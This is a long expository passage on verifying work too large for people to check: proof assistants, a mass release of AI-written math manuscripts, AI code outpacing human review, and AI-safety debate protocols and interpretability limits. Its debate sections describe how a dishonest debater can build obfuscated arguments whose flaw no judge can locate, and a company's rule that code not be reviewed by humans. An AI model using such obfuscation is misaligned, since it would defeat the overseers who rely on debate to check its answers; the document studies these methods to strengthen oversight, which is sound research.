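With the proof assistant, a contributor could prove one small result without knowing what anyone else was doing, because the program would reject it if it did not fit. In Amdahl's terms, the computer took over part of the work that people could not share, but not all of it, since Hales still had to write a book-length plan of the proof for the others to follow. The formal proof follows this revised plan, so it establishes the theorem but does not certify every line of the 1998 version, for which Hales and colleagues had already published corrections.

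### Proofs that nobody can survey

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had anticipated some of this in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), written about Appel and Haken's computer proof. He argued that mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a competent person can go through it and see that the conclusion follows. The four-colour proof convinced people, and he accepted that somebody could formalise it, but no mathematician had surveyed the computer's part. To accept the theorem, mathematicians had to rely on evidence that the computer had worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument.

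Tymoczko compared this to a story about Martian mathematicians and their extraordinarily able colleague, Simon. At first Simon gives proofs that the others can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are beyond them, and they come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. They may be right to trust him, but they can't see for themselves that his results are true.

A proof assistant is much better than Simon. People need to trust only the small core of a general checker that many others have used and examined, instead of a program written for a single proof. They also have to read the final statement and its definitions to make sure that the formal sentence about spheres matches what Kepler meant. Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in a proof assistant in 2005.

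None of this makes the proofs surveyable. Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveyability was never part of what makes something a proof, and that mathematicians want it because it lets them check. On that view, a proof assistant supplies the missing check. Teller's answer is convincing about correctness, but someone who wants to know why no arrangement is better than the pyramid will learn little from hearing that a computer ruled out thousands of alternatives one by one. Chess players have the same problem with endgame databases.

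### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At three hours per group, all 372 would have taken about 1,100 hours. If each manuscript needed two referees for 20 hours each, the review would take nearly 29,000 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work for one person.

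Most of this work can easily be split among many people, unlike the proof of the Kepler conjecture. On the same assumptions, 100 mathematicians could finish in a little over seven weeks. But the manuscripts cover number theory, geometry, logic and other fields, and only a few people may be qualified to judge any one manuscript.

Some of the manuscripts also depend on each other. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. Someone refereeing only one of those two might have checked every line, taken the earlier result on trust, and approved the paper. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts at the same time, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

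#### What the computer had checked

OpenAI released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. If each group has one main result, that is about 156 checked by computer and 216 not. An OpenAI representative told the website Retraction Watch that the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Both figures could be right, since OpenAI may have checked some results in other ways.

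Few of the results were independently confirmed in the weeks after the release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not confirmed the best-known claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. A group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the findings either. OpenAI says its audit found the problems behind the withdrawals and revisions, though Mint credits researchers with finding errors in some of the papers. Experts often take months or years to accept a major proof, so none of this suggests that most of the results are wrong.

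#### Proofs for people to read

A Lean version is little help to mathematicians who want to use the ideas. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) retells an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague tried to read a manuscript about a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so hard to understand that he would have rejected it immediately as a referee. This is one person's reaction to one manuscript, but he is the sort of reader who should have been able to follow it.

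Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. This answer is poor evidence against the result, since the model may have been unable to follow the argument. But it does show that someone without the right expertise cannot settle whether the result is correct by asking another model.

Rewriting the proofs for human readers had barely begun. Someone had edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function, which contains one of the most important claims, to make it easier to read. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups, and International Business Times notes that the company did not release the prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI plans better explanations and citations in future releases.

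An earlier, smaller release in August, of ten results from an internal version of OpenAI's Astra, had more human involvement. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and that every argument has a Lean certificate. Experts still spent days going through nearly 250 pages, and told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A proof assistant cannot detect missing citations, because they don't affect whether a proof is valid. But if the model took an idea from an earlier paper, that paper is part of the explanation of how it found the proof.

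### Code written faster than people review it

Software companies have faced the same imbalance for longer, and some have measured it. Programmers usually submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

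Output per developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 per cent to about 21 per cent. Automated reviewers covered about 19 per cent of pull requests at first and 84 per cent by the end.

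The total amount of careful human review increased, even though the share of pull requests that people commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company had about 310 at the end. People commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the 310. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

The extra code did not cause an obvious drop in quality. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests undoing an earlier change did not rise, and that authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. They warn that these measures miss many defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code.

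Code review's second purpose is to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. A flat rate of reversals does not measure whether anyone still has that knowledge. If a program fails in a year, someone will have to explain why, and about a third of the changes will never have had a reviewer. The original author may not be much help if an AI tool wrote the change.

Developers interviewed and surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. They also use AI to understand changes and decide which ones deserve their attention. Some companies have gone further. The software firm StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

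### Splitting up the thinking

So far the people involved have divided the reading and checking. In the late 2010s, the research nonprofit Ought studied a more ambitious idea called factored cognition. It investigated whether a group can solve a hard problem when each member makes only a small contribution and never sees the whole. If that worked, people could in principle divide even the task of seeing how the steps fit together.

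In Ought's relay experiments, programmers worked one after another on mathematical puzzles that required writing a program. Each had about ten minutes before the next person took over with only the code and notes left behind. The experiments tested how much of a person's thinking could be passed on this way.

The time limit restricts how much each person can pass on. At Brysbaert's average speed, a person reads about 2,400 words in ten minutes. If the notes are 1,200 words long, each person spends half their turn reading them. If the notes reach 2,400 words, reading takes the whole turn, and adding more people doesn't help. A relay can therefore make progress only while the state of the problem fits into a short note, or if someone splits the problem into smaller questions whose answers fit into one.

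Ought tried that second approach in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, 2020). The researchers wrote short structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step was valid, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. The group could identify some of the false claims because at least one step in the argument looked implausible. However, participants disagreed a lot about individual steps, so the method was unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps.

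Disagreement of this kind is a bigger problem for longer arguments. If people wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound steps, a sound argument with five steps has a 77 per cent chance of passing, but one with 50 steps has only an 8 per cent chance. The group could accept arguments with a few rejected steps, but then a false argument with a single bad step would pass too.

### A flaw that neither side can find

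If no group has time to check every step, someone has to choose which ones. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a second AI system should choose. In their debate method, one system defends an answer and the other attacks it. Each round narrows the argument to a smaller claim, until a person can judge it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large pull request. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces through the function to show that it doesn't. The critic then disputes one line of the trace, which uses a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the product runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

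The method works as long as the critic can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that the critic often can't. They ran debates between people, mostly about physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could usually build an argument that was wrong somewhere without either side knowing where. They call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one.

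Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests prove that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors by arguing that there are none below a certain size and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who knew which one would be much closer to factoring the number. If the debater keeps dividing each range in two, twenty rounds produce over a million ranges, and the claim is true for nearly all of them. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn that searching for factors is a suspicious way to argue.

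The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. The dishonest debater builds one by picking supporting claims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Each claim must also be substantial enough to help the argument if the claim is false. After picking many such claims, the debater usually has several false ones to build on but doesn't know which they are. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

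Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge who distrusts all such arguments may reject some honest ones. In one honest argument about physics, the debater had written out about 30 steps, which was less than half of the total. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable. Even a judge who was 99 per cent sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74 per cent sure that all of them were right.

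The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture were in a similar position. They checked many statements and found every one correct, but they would most likely have found the same if the proof had contained a single well-hidden flaw. The theorem turned out to be true, though their checks could not have established that.

#### Reasons that an expert cannot hand over

Barnes and Christiano trace the problem partly to how experts know things. Concepts and instincts learned from many earlier cases may justify an expert's 90 per cent confidence in an answer. But if the expert turns them into steps that a layperson can check, the argument may become so long and unfamiliar that the expert can't reliably find errors in it. KataGo's developer described much the same difficulty with move 37.

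An honest debater may therefore have to defend its answer with an argument quite unlike the reasoning that produced it. Such an argument could be sound without being faithful to that reasoning. Even a debate that works perfectly only verifies the output, so anyone who wants to reconstruct the system's reasoning would still have to test the winning argument against the system itself.

### Letting the critic be unsure

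Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, breaks the problem into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then pick a claim whose estimate is too high or too low and say which. They repeat this with the chosen claim, and at the last stage a person judges the answer. The prover is rewarded in proportion to the errors it correctly identifies.

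Suppose a dishonest prover offers 20 claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 5 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, and the estimate for it will be wrong by only five percentage points, so the reward is small. If the prover repeats this inside that claim, the next error will be about a quarter of a percentage point, so it gains almost nothing from a flaw that it can't locate either.

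The cost of this rule is that the estimator can also cast doubt on an honest argument by giving many of its claims a slightly low probability. An honest prover can be sure of winning only under two assumptions. It must be able to answer every smaller question that might come up, and its argument must be stable:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × (largest chance that any one claim is wrong)

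The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. When it is low, small doubts about the claims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most of 99 published studies support it, and the prover says that 66 do. The conclusion would be wrong only if at least 17 of those 66 studies, about one in four, were flawed or misdescribed, so ρ is about 4. If the prover says that only 50 support it, a single bad study could reverse the result, and ρ is 50.

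When no stable argument exists, an honest prover can lose despite being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules otherwise provide no way to distinguish an honest but fragile argument from a dishonest one. Requiring stability excludes most mathematical proofs, since every step in them has to hold. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate the rest. A computer would check the parts where one error is fatal, and people would judge the parts where the evidence is uncertain but plentiful.

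The guarantee also applies only on average across many questions, so the rules may still give the wrong result on a particular one. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of claims at each stage. This factor is about 33,000 for five claims and over a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists, because the procedure that constructs it requires the true answers. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

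*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. Under its rules, the critic can win immediately by showing that an argument is too sensitive. Otherwise the critic picks one claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If the conclusion is false, the critic has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false claim. This works on each question rather than on average.

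This can save a great deal of checking. If each claim rests on 99 others, an argument three levels deep has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a flaw, so about 190 debates would find one with 95 per cent probability. If ρ is 99, as when every claim must be true, the saving disappears. Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules can do substantially better if it uses people's answers without knowing how they arrive at them.

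### Trials with human judges

These theorems concern idealised debaters and assume that a person always judges simple questions correctly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. For comparison, some participants questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong.

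| How people reached an answer | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning one model | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Reading a debate alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Reading a debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Reading a debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. People who read a debate on their own ended only slightly above that, although they had started considerably lower. The votes reuse answers people gave individually, so they are not separate evidence that debate works, but they suggest that combining independent judgements helps.

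Discussion did not make people more accurate. In the groups that met, 63.0 per cent of people were right after reading the debate and 62.2 per cent after discussing it for up to ten minutes. People's confidence was more useful for identifying correct answers. In the combined debate and discussion data, 61 per cent of all answers were right after the debate, compared with 75 per cent of those given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about 28 per cent of answers met that threshold.

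The trial did not test arguments that are too long to read. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a person could read the whole debate in under three minutes. Nobody broke the claims into smaller ones, and an obfuscated argument would hardly fit into one debater's 300 words.

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, which matters because people already delegate so much reading to them. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In panels of three copies that did not have to agree, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Nineteen copies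 of one model would probably miss many of the same flaws, so their combined chance of finding one could be far below 98.6 per cent.

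## Limits that remain when everything can be inspected

More readers can get through a longer record, and better logging can fill its gaps, but other limits would remain even for a tireless investigator who had every record and could run and alter the system at will. The explanation might still be too long for anyone to use, or several incompatible explanations might fit the evidence equally well. Finding the best one might take more computation than any computer could do. People are also poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation, even a good one.

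### When no short account exists

If a program approves or rejects loans based on 20 yes-or-no answers, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. The program could approve or reject each set, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible patterns of decisions.

Now suppose that the explanation has to fit on one page of 3,000 characters. At 8 bits per character that is 24,000 bits, and there are fewer than 2^24,001 different texts of that length or shorter. Each text can exactly describe at most one pattern, so the share of patterns that fit on a page is below

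2^24,001 / 2^1,048,576 = 2^(−1,024,575)

This is so close to zero that a pattern chosen at random would almost certainly not fit. Writing it down would take about 44 pages, as many as listing all the decisions. A cleverer notation would not help, because the argument depends only on the number of texts, not on what they mean.

Accepting an approximate account helps surprisingly little. By a similar count, even the best one-page description of almost any of these patterns would let a reader correctly predict only about 59 per cent of the decisions, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin.

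Nobody picks a lending program at random, though. Real decisions probably depend on a few things such as income and debts, and training favours networks that pick up such regularities. A network is also a description of its own behaviour, usually far shorter than a list of all its possible answers, but it can still be much too long for a person. At 16 bits each, the 109 million parameters of the chess network Leela would fill nearly 73,000 pages like these. There may be a much shorter account of how Leela plays, and failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists, because no general method can work out the length of the shortest description of something.

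#### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Simple arithmetic is a useful test because the methods taught at school fit on a page. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer questions such as 226 − 68 without writing out any steps. Their main results are for Llama3-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters. When they replaced the activity of all components outside a certain set with its average, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

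Within that set, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers accounted for most of the computation for each operation. Most of them respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of those numbers. Another might be active whenever the first number is even. No single neuron picks out 158, but many of them each raise its probability a little, which makes it the most probable answer.

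Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these 3,200 neurons to a pattern a person can recognise. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the sums that fit the pattern fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. It did not fall further partly because each sum also relies on other patterns.

The short explanation that the model adds up many rules of thumb is apparently true. It explains why the model makes mistakes that someone using the school method would not, but a reader can't use it to predict which sums the model will get wrong. Counting the matching neurons doesn't help, because sums the model got wrong had more of them on average than sums it got right. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker in the sums it got wrong, so a reader would need to know how strongly each neuron contributes. At one line of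 80 characters per neuron, that list would take about 85 pages for subtraction alone.

The 96 per cent figure is also less useful than it looks, because it covers only sums that the model got right, and people more often want an explanation for a wrong answer. The result may not apply to every model either. Llama3-8B reads a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might use something closer to the school method.

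#### Orbits without Newton's law

A system can also predict very well without using the short account that people already have. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. One depended on a single mass and not on distance. The predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities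 led to Newton's law every time.

This is good evidence that the network was not using Newton's law, but the strange formulas describe what it did on a new task after more training, not how it predicts orbits. It could have been using some other simple method that Vafa and colleagues did not look for.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found some support for that possibility. They traced part of the problem to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each, so it had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't locate a planet precisely enough to work out its distance from the sun.

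Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions they could use. They then probed the activations for forces and for the dimensions of an ellipse, scoring a perfect match as 1. A network that used only the last two positions scored about 0.999 for forces and about 0.9 for ellipses. A network that used 100 positions scored about 0.9 for forces and 0.998 for ellipses, and its predictions were better. An investigator who looked only for forces in the second network would have found a mediocre match and missed a simple account based on Kepler's ellipses.

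These networks followed a single planet around a fixed sun, so the results do not show what the network of Vafa and colleagues was doing. Liu and colleagues also used only probes and did not intervene to test whether the networks used what the probes found. Still, the two studies together give good reason not to conclude that a system has no short explanation just because the expected one does not fit.

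The board game Othello provides another example. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones. The networks apparently tracked only as much of the board as they needed to predict a legal move.

### Several accounts that fit equally well

A short account that passes every test may not be the only one that does. For example, a network that has to answer yes when exactly one of two statements is true could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check whether the first is true without the second, then whether the second is true without the first. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps are different.

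Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on this task and asked which steps it used. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible part of it. They found 85 different parts that gave perfect answers on their own. They could interpret each part as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which makes over 45,000 accounts of the same network.

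They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible methods and looking for places in the network that could hold the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the activations there changed the output exactly as the method predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. Interventions are the strongest test investigators have of whether an account is faithful, but these interventions could not rule out either of two incompatible accounts.

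The problem grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation. But networks that learned several tasks at once allowed fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

This experiment probably exaggerates the problem for larger systems. Its two yes-or-no inputs produce only four cases, apart from random noise the researchers added, and four cases rule out few accounts. A part of the network that works on its own may also contribute little when the whole network is running. Méloux and colleagues accept that a language model may be different, but say someone needs to show why the problem would disappear. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 adequate circuits in the last few layers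 alone.

If several accounts of a network's computation pass the same tests, whether the choice between them matters depends on why someone wants an account. Physicists use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, whichever is convenient, because the two describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to correct a network's output could choose an account the same way. A court that wants to know whether a lending program inferred applicants' ethnicity from their other answers cannot, because one account might include that step and another leave it out. Researchers who simplify an attribution graph by hand may be choosing one of many versions that would pass the same tests.

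#### Scores for each input

Many widely used tools give each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied a group of methods that includes two of the most common, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In all of them, the scores have to add up:

sum of the scores = output for this case − average output for a set of comparison cases

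Suppose a lending program looks only at income and gives an applicant a 50 per cent chance of approval, which is also the average for the comparison group. Because income is the only input, its score must be the applicant's chance minus the average, which is zero. The applicant would naturally misread this as meaning that income made no difference. Earning £1,000 more might raise the chance to 60 per cent under one such program and lower it to 40 per cent under another. Income scores zero in both, so the applicant cannot use the score to decide what to do.

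Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any two ways a model might respond to a small change in an input, there are models that respond in those two ways but have the same score for that input. The proof covers any type of model flexible enough to respond in both ways, including ordinary neural networks. Without further assumptions about the model, nobody can be sure that using the scores to predict its response will be more accurate than guessing.

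The theorem covers all possible models, but training might not produce the problematic ones. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if small changes to the input mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on both questions. Some simpler methods did better on tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

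*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs carry nearly the same information, such as income and income tax, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Retraining can produce an equally accurate model that relies on tax instead of income, so a ranking that is right about one model is wrong about the other. This is less of a problem for someone reconstructing a single output, because they only need to explain the model that produced it.

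### Questions that take too long to answer

A question can be too hard to answer even when it is precise and has only one correct answer. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. The editor could tell a rejected author that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The editor could also say that the program rejects every paper of more than ten pages in small type, or that it accepts only one in 20 papers that cite nothing from the journal.

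Each answer corresponds to a question one could ask about any program that makes yes-or-no decisions from yes-or-no facts. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard these questions are to answer for decision trees, linear models and neural networks. A linear model adds up points for each fact and compares the total with a threshold.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
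| Would changing at most k facts reverse the decision? | Quick | Quick | Hard to find (NP-complete) |
| Is there a set of at most k facts that guarantees the decision? | Hard to find (NP-complete) | Quick | Hard to find and to check (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Does this particular set of facts guarantee the decision? | Quick | Quick | Hard to confirm (coNP-complete) |
| With some facts fixed, how many cases would the model accept? | Quick | Hard to count (#P-complete) | Hard to count (#P-complete) |

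"Quick" means that the time grows in proportion to some fixed power of the size of the problem, so doubling the size might multiply the time by four or eight. For an NP-complete question, anyone can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. Someone who suggests deleting two formulas can run the program on the altered paper and see whether the program accepts it. For a coNP-complete question, anyone can quickly check a counterexample, such as a long paper in small type that the program accepts, which would refute the editor's claim. But nobody knows a quick way to be sure that no such paper exists.

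Even checking a proposed answer to a Σ₂ᵖ-complete question is as hard as solving an NP-complete one. #P-complete questions involve counting every solution instead of finding one, and computer scientists think they are harder still.

Suppose a program uses 100 yes-or-no facts and someone claims that ten of them guarantee a rejection. The other 90 could take 2^90 combinations of values. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 39 billion years to try them all.

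Barceló and colleagues also found that, under certain assumptions, the question about changing facts is harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic.

These results depend on widely believed but unproved assumptions about what computers can do quickly. They also describe the worst case, and a particular network might have a structure that makes the answer easy to find. A model that a computer can analyse quickly can still be too hard for a person to follow, like Michie's decision tree for chess. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

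Sampling can often replace an impossible search. An investigator could keep the ten facts fixed, choose the other 90 at random, and run the program 10,000 times. If it rejected every case, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would accept fewer than about three in 10,000 such cases. That is good enough for most purposes, but it is not a guarantee. If the program accepted one combination in a trillion, the sample would almost certainly miss it, which would matter a great deal if somebody could find that combination and use it deliberately.

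### Feeling that one understands

Some of the best evidence that people misjudge explanations comes from professionals. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research and her colleagues gave 11 AI professionals at the company two popular tools that chart what a model relies on. The model was trained on income data from the 1994 US census.

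The charts sometimes helped people notice missing data. More often, people trusted them too much or misread them, and some could not say what the charts showed. The tools made participants keener to deploy the model, even when they felt something was wrong, and even when the researchers had manipulated the charts so that the explanations made no sense. Harmanpreet Kaur, one of the researchers, said she was particularly surprised that people made up stories to justify oddities in the data.

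Eleven people is a small group, but a survey of around 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion. Many were willing to use the charts to decide whether to deploy a model, even though they admitted they did not understand the mathematics behind them. The survey recruited people through mailing lists and social media, so it can't measure how common this is in the profession, but it does show that technical training is not enough to prevent it.

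More detail may not help. In an earlier study of non-experts, Vaughan found that making a model transparent could make its mistakes harder to detect and correct, because there was too much information to take in.

A false explanation can still be useful. The computer scientist Mark Riedl remembers commentators discussing what AlphaGo was seeing and thinking during its match against Lee Sedol. He said AlphaGo didn't work that way, but he felt the commentary was essential to understanding what was happening. It helped viewers follow the game, but it could easily have left them thinking they understood the program too.

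#### Asking for predictions instead

Simulatability tests measure whether people can predict a system's output, rather than how well they think they understand it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, the output and the explanation, then predict what the system would do if the input were slightly different. Counterfactual simulation is usually a better test of a reconstruction, because an explanation such as "the applicant has too much debt" reveals the original decision, but predicting the decision if the debt were half as large is harder.

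Prediction accuracy needs a baseline. If a program rejects 90 per cent of applicants, someone who always predicts a rejection will be right 90 per cent of the time without understanding the program. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests in two phases whether people and language models predict better once they have an explanation.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models in place of people. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their own answers, and other models tried to predict how the first models would behave. The explanations improved the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. Self-explanations therefore contain information about how a model decides,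 although most of the errors remained.

It is less clear whether explanations that help a model also help people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a model stands in for the human reader. It has the same architecture as the model it has to predict, so it might use details that mean nothing to a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make their predictions without using the explanations. Comparing predictions with and without an explanation partly corrects for this, but better predictions by a model still do not show that the explanation would help a person.

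The same model can also give different answers to the same question. If it answers X in 80 per cent of runs and Y in the rest, someone who understood it perfectly could predict a single run correctly only 80 per cent of the time, and would do better to predict the percentages. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this variation. It adds that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse, so the explanation may describe a somewhat different process from the one that produced the original output.

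Investigators can test their explanation of a system by writing down what they expect it to do on altered inputs, and how confident they are, before they run it. If they are right in only six of the ten cases they felt sure about, the explanation is less reliable than they thought, which they would not have learned by rereading it.

### Narrow questions and approximate accounts

Many useful questions are narrow enough to avoid these limits. Suppose a program rejects a loan application with 100 yes-or-no answers, and the applicant asks whether changing three or fewer of them would have led to approval. There are only 166,750 such changes, so a computer testing 1,000 a second could try them all in under three minutes.

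The result is exact. It doesn't depend on whether the program has a short description or on which account of its internal steps is right, and nobody has to interpret a score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same approach, deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times.

However, the question has to stay narrow, because allowing up to six changes would take about 15 days at the same speed, and allowing up to ten would take over 600 years. An exact answer can also be useless. The search might find that the applicant would have got the loan if they had been under 30, or if they had given a combination of answers that no real person could give. The answer also applies only to that applicant.

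People need a general account of how a program makes its decisions, and that account will usually be approximate. It is much more useful if it comes with a measured accuracy and the range of cases it covers. The claim "The program mostly looks at debt and income" is hard to test, but anyone with access to the program can check the claim "Debt and income alone predict 93 per cent of its decisions on applications from employed people". Readers can also see from the second claim that they shouldn't rely on it for the self-employed.

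Researchers can also use an approximate account of a network to predict how the network will fail. If the network with the longer memory in Liu and colleagues' experiment works by continuing an ellipse, it should wrongly predict that a planet will stay close to its old ellipse when a second large planet pulls it off its path. Researchers could test this by adding a planet to the simulation.
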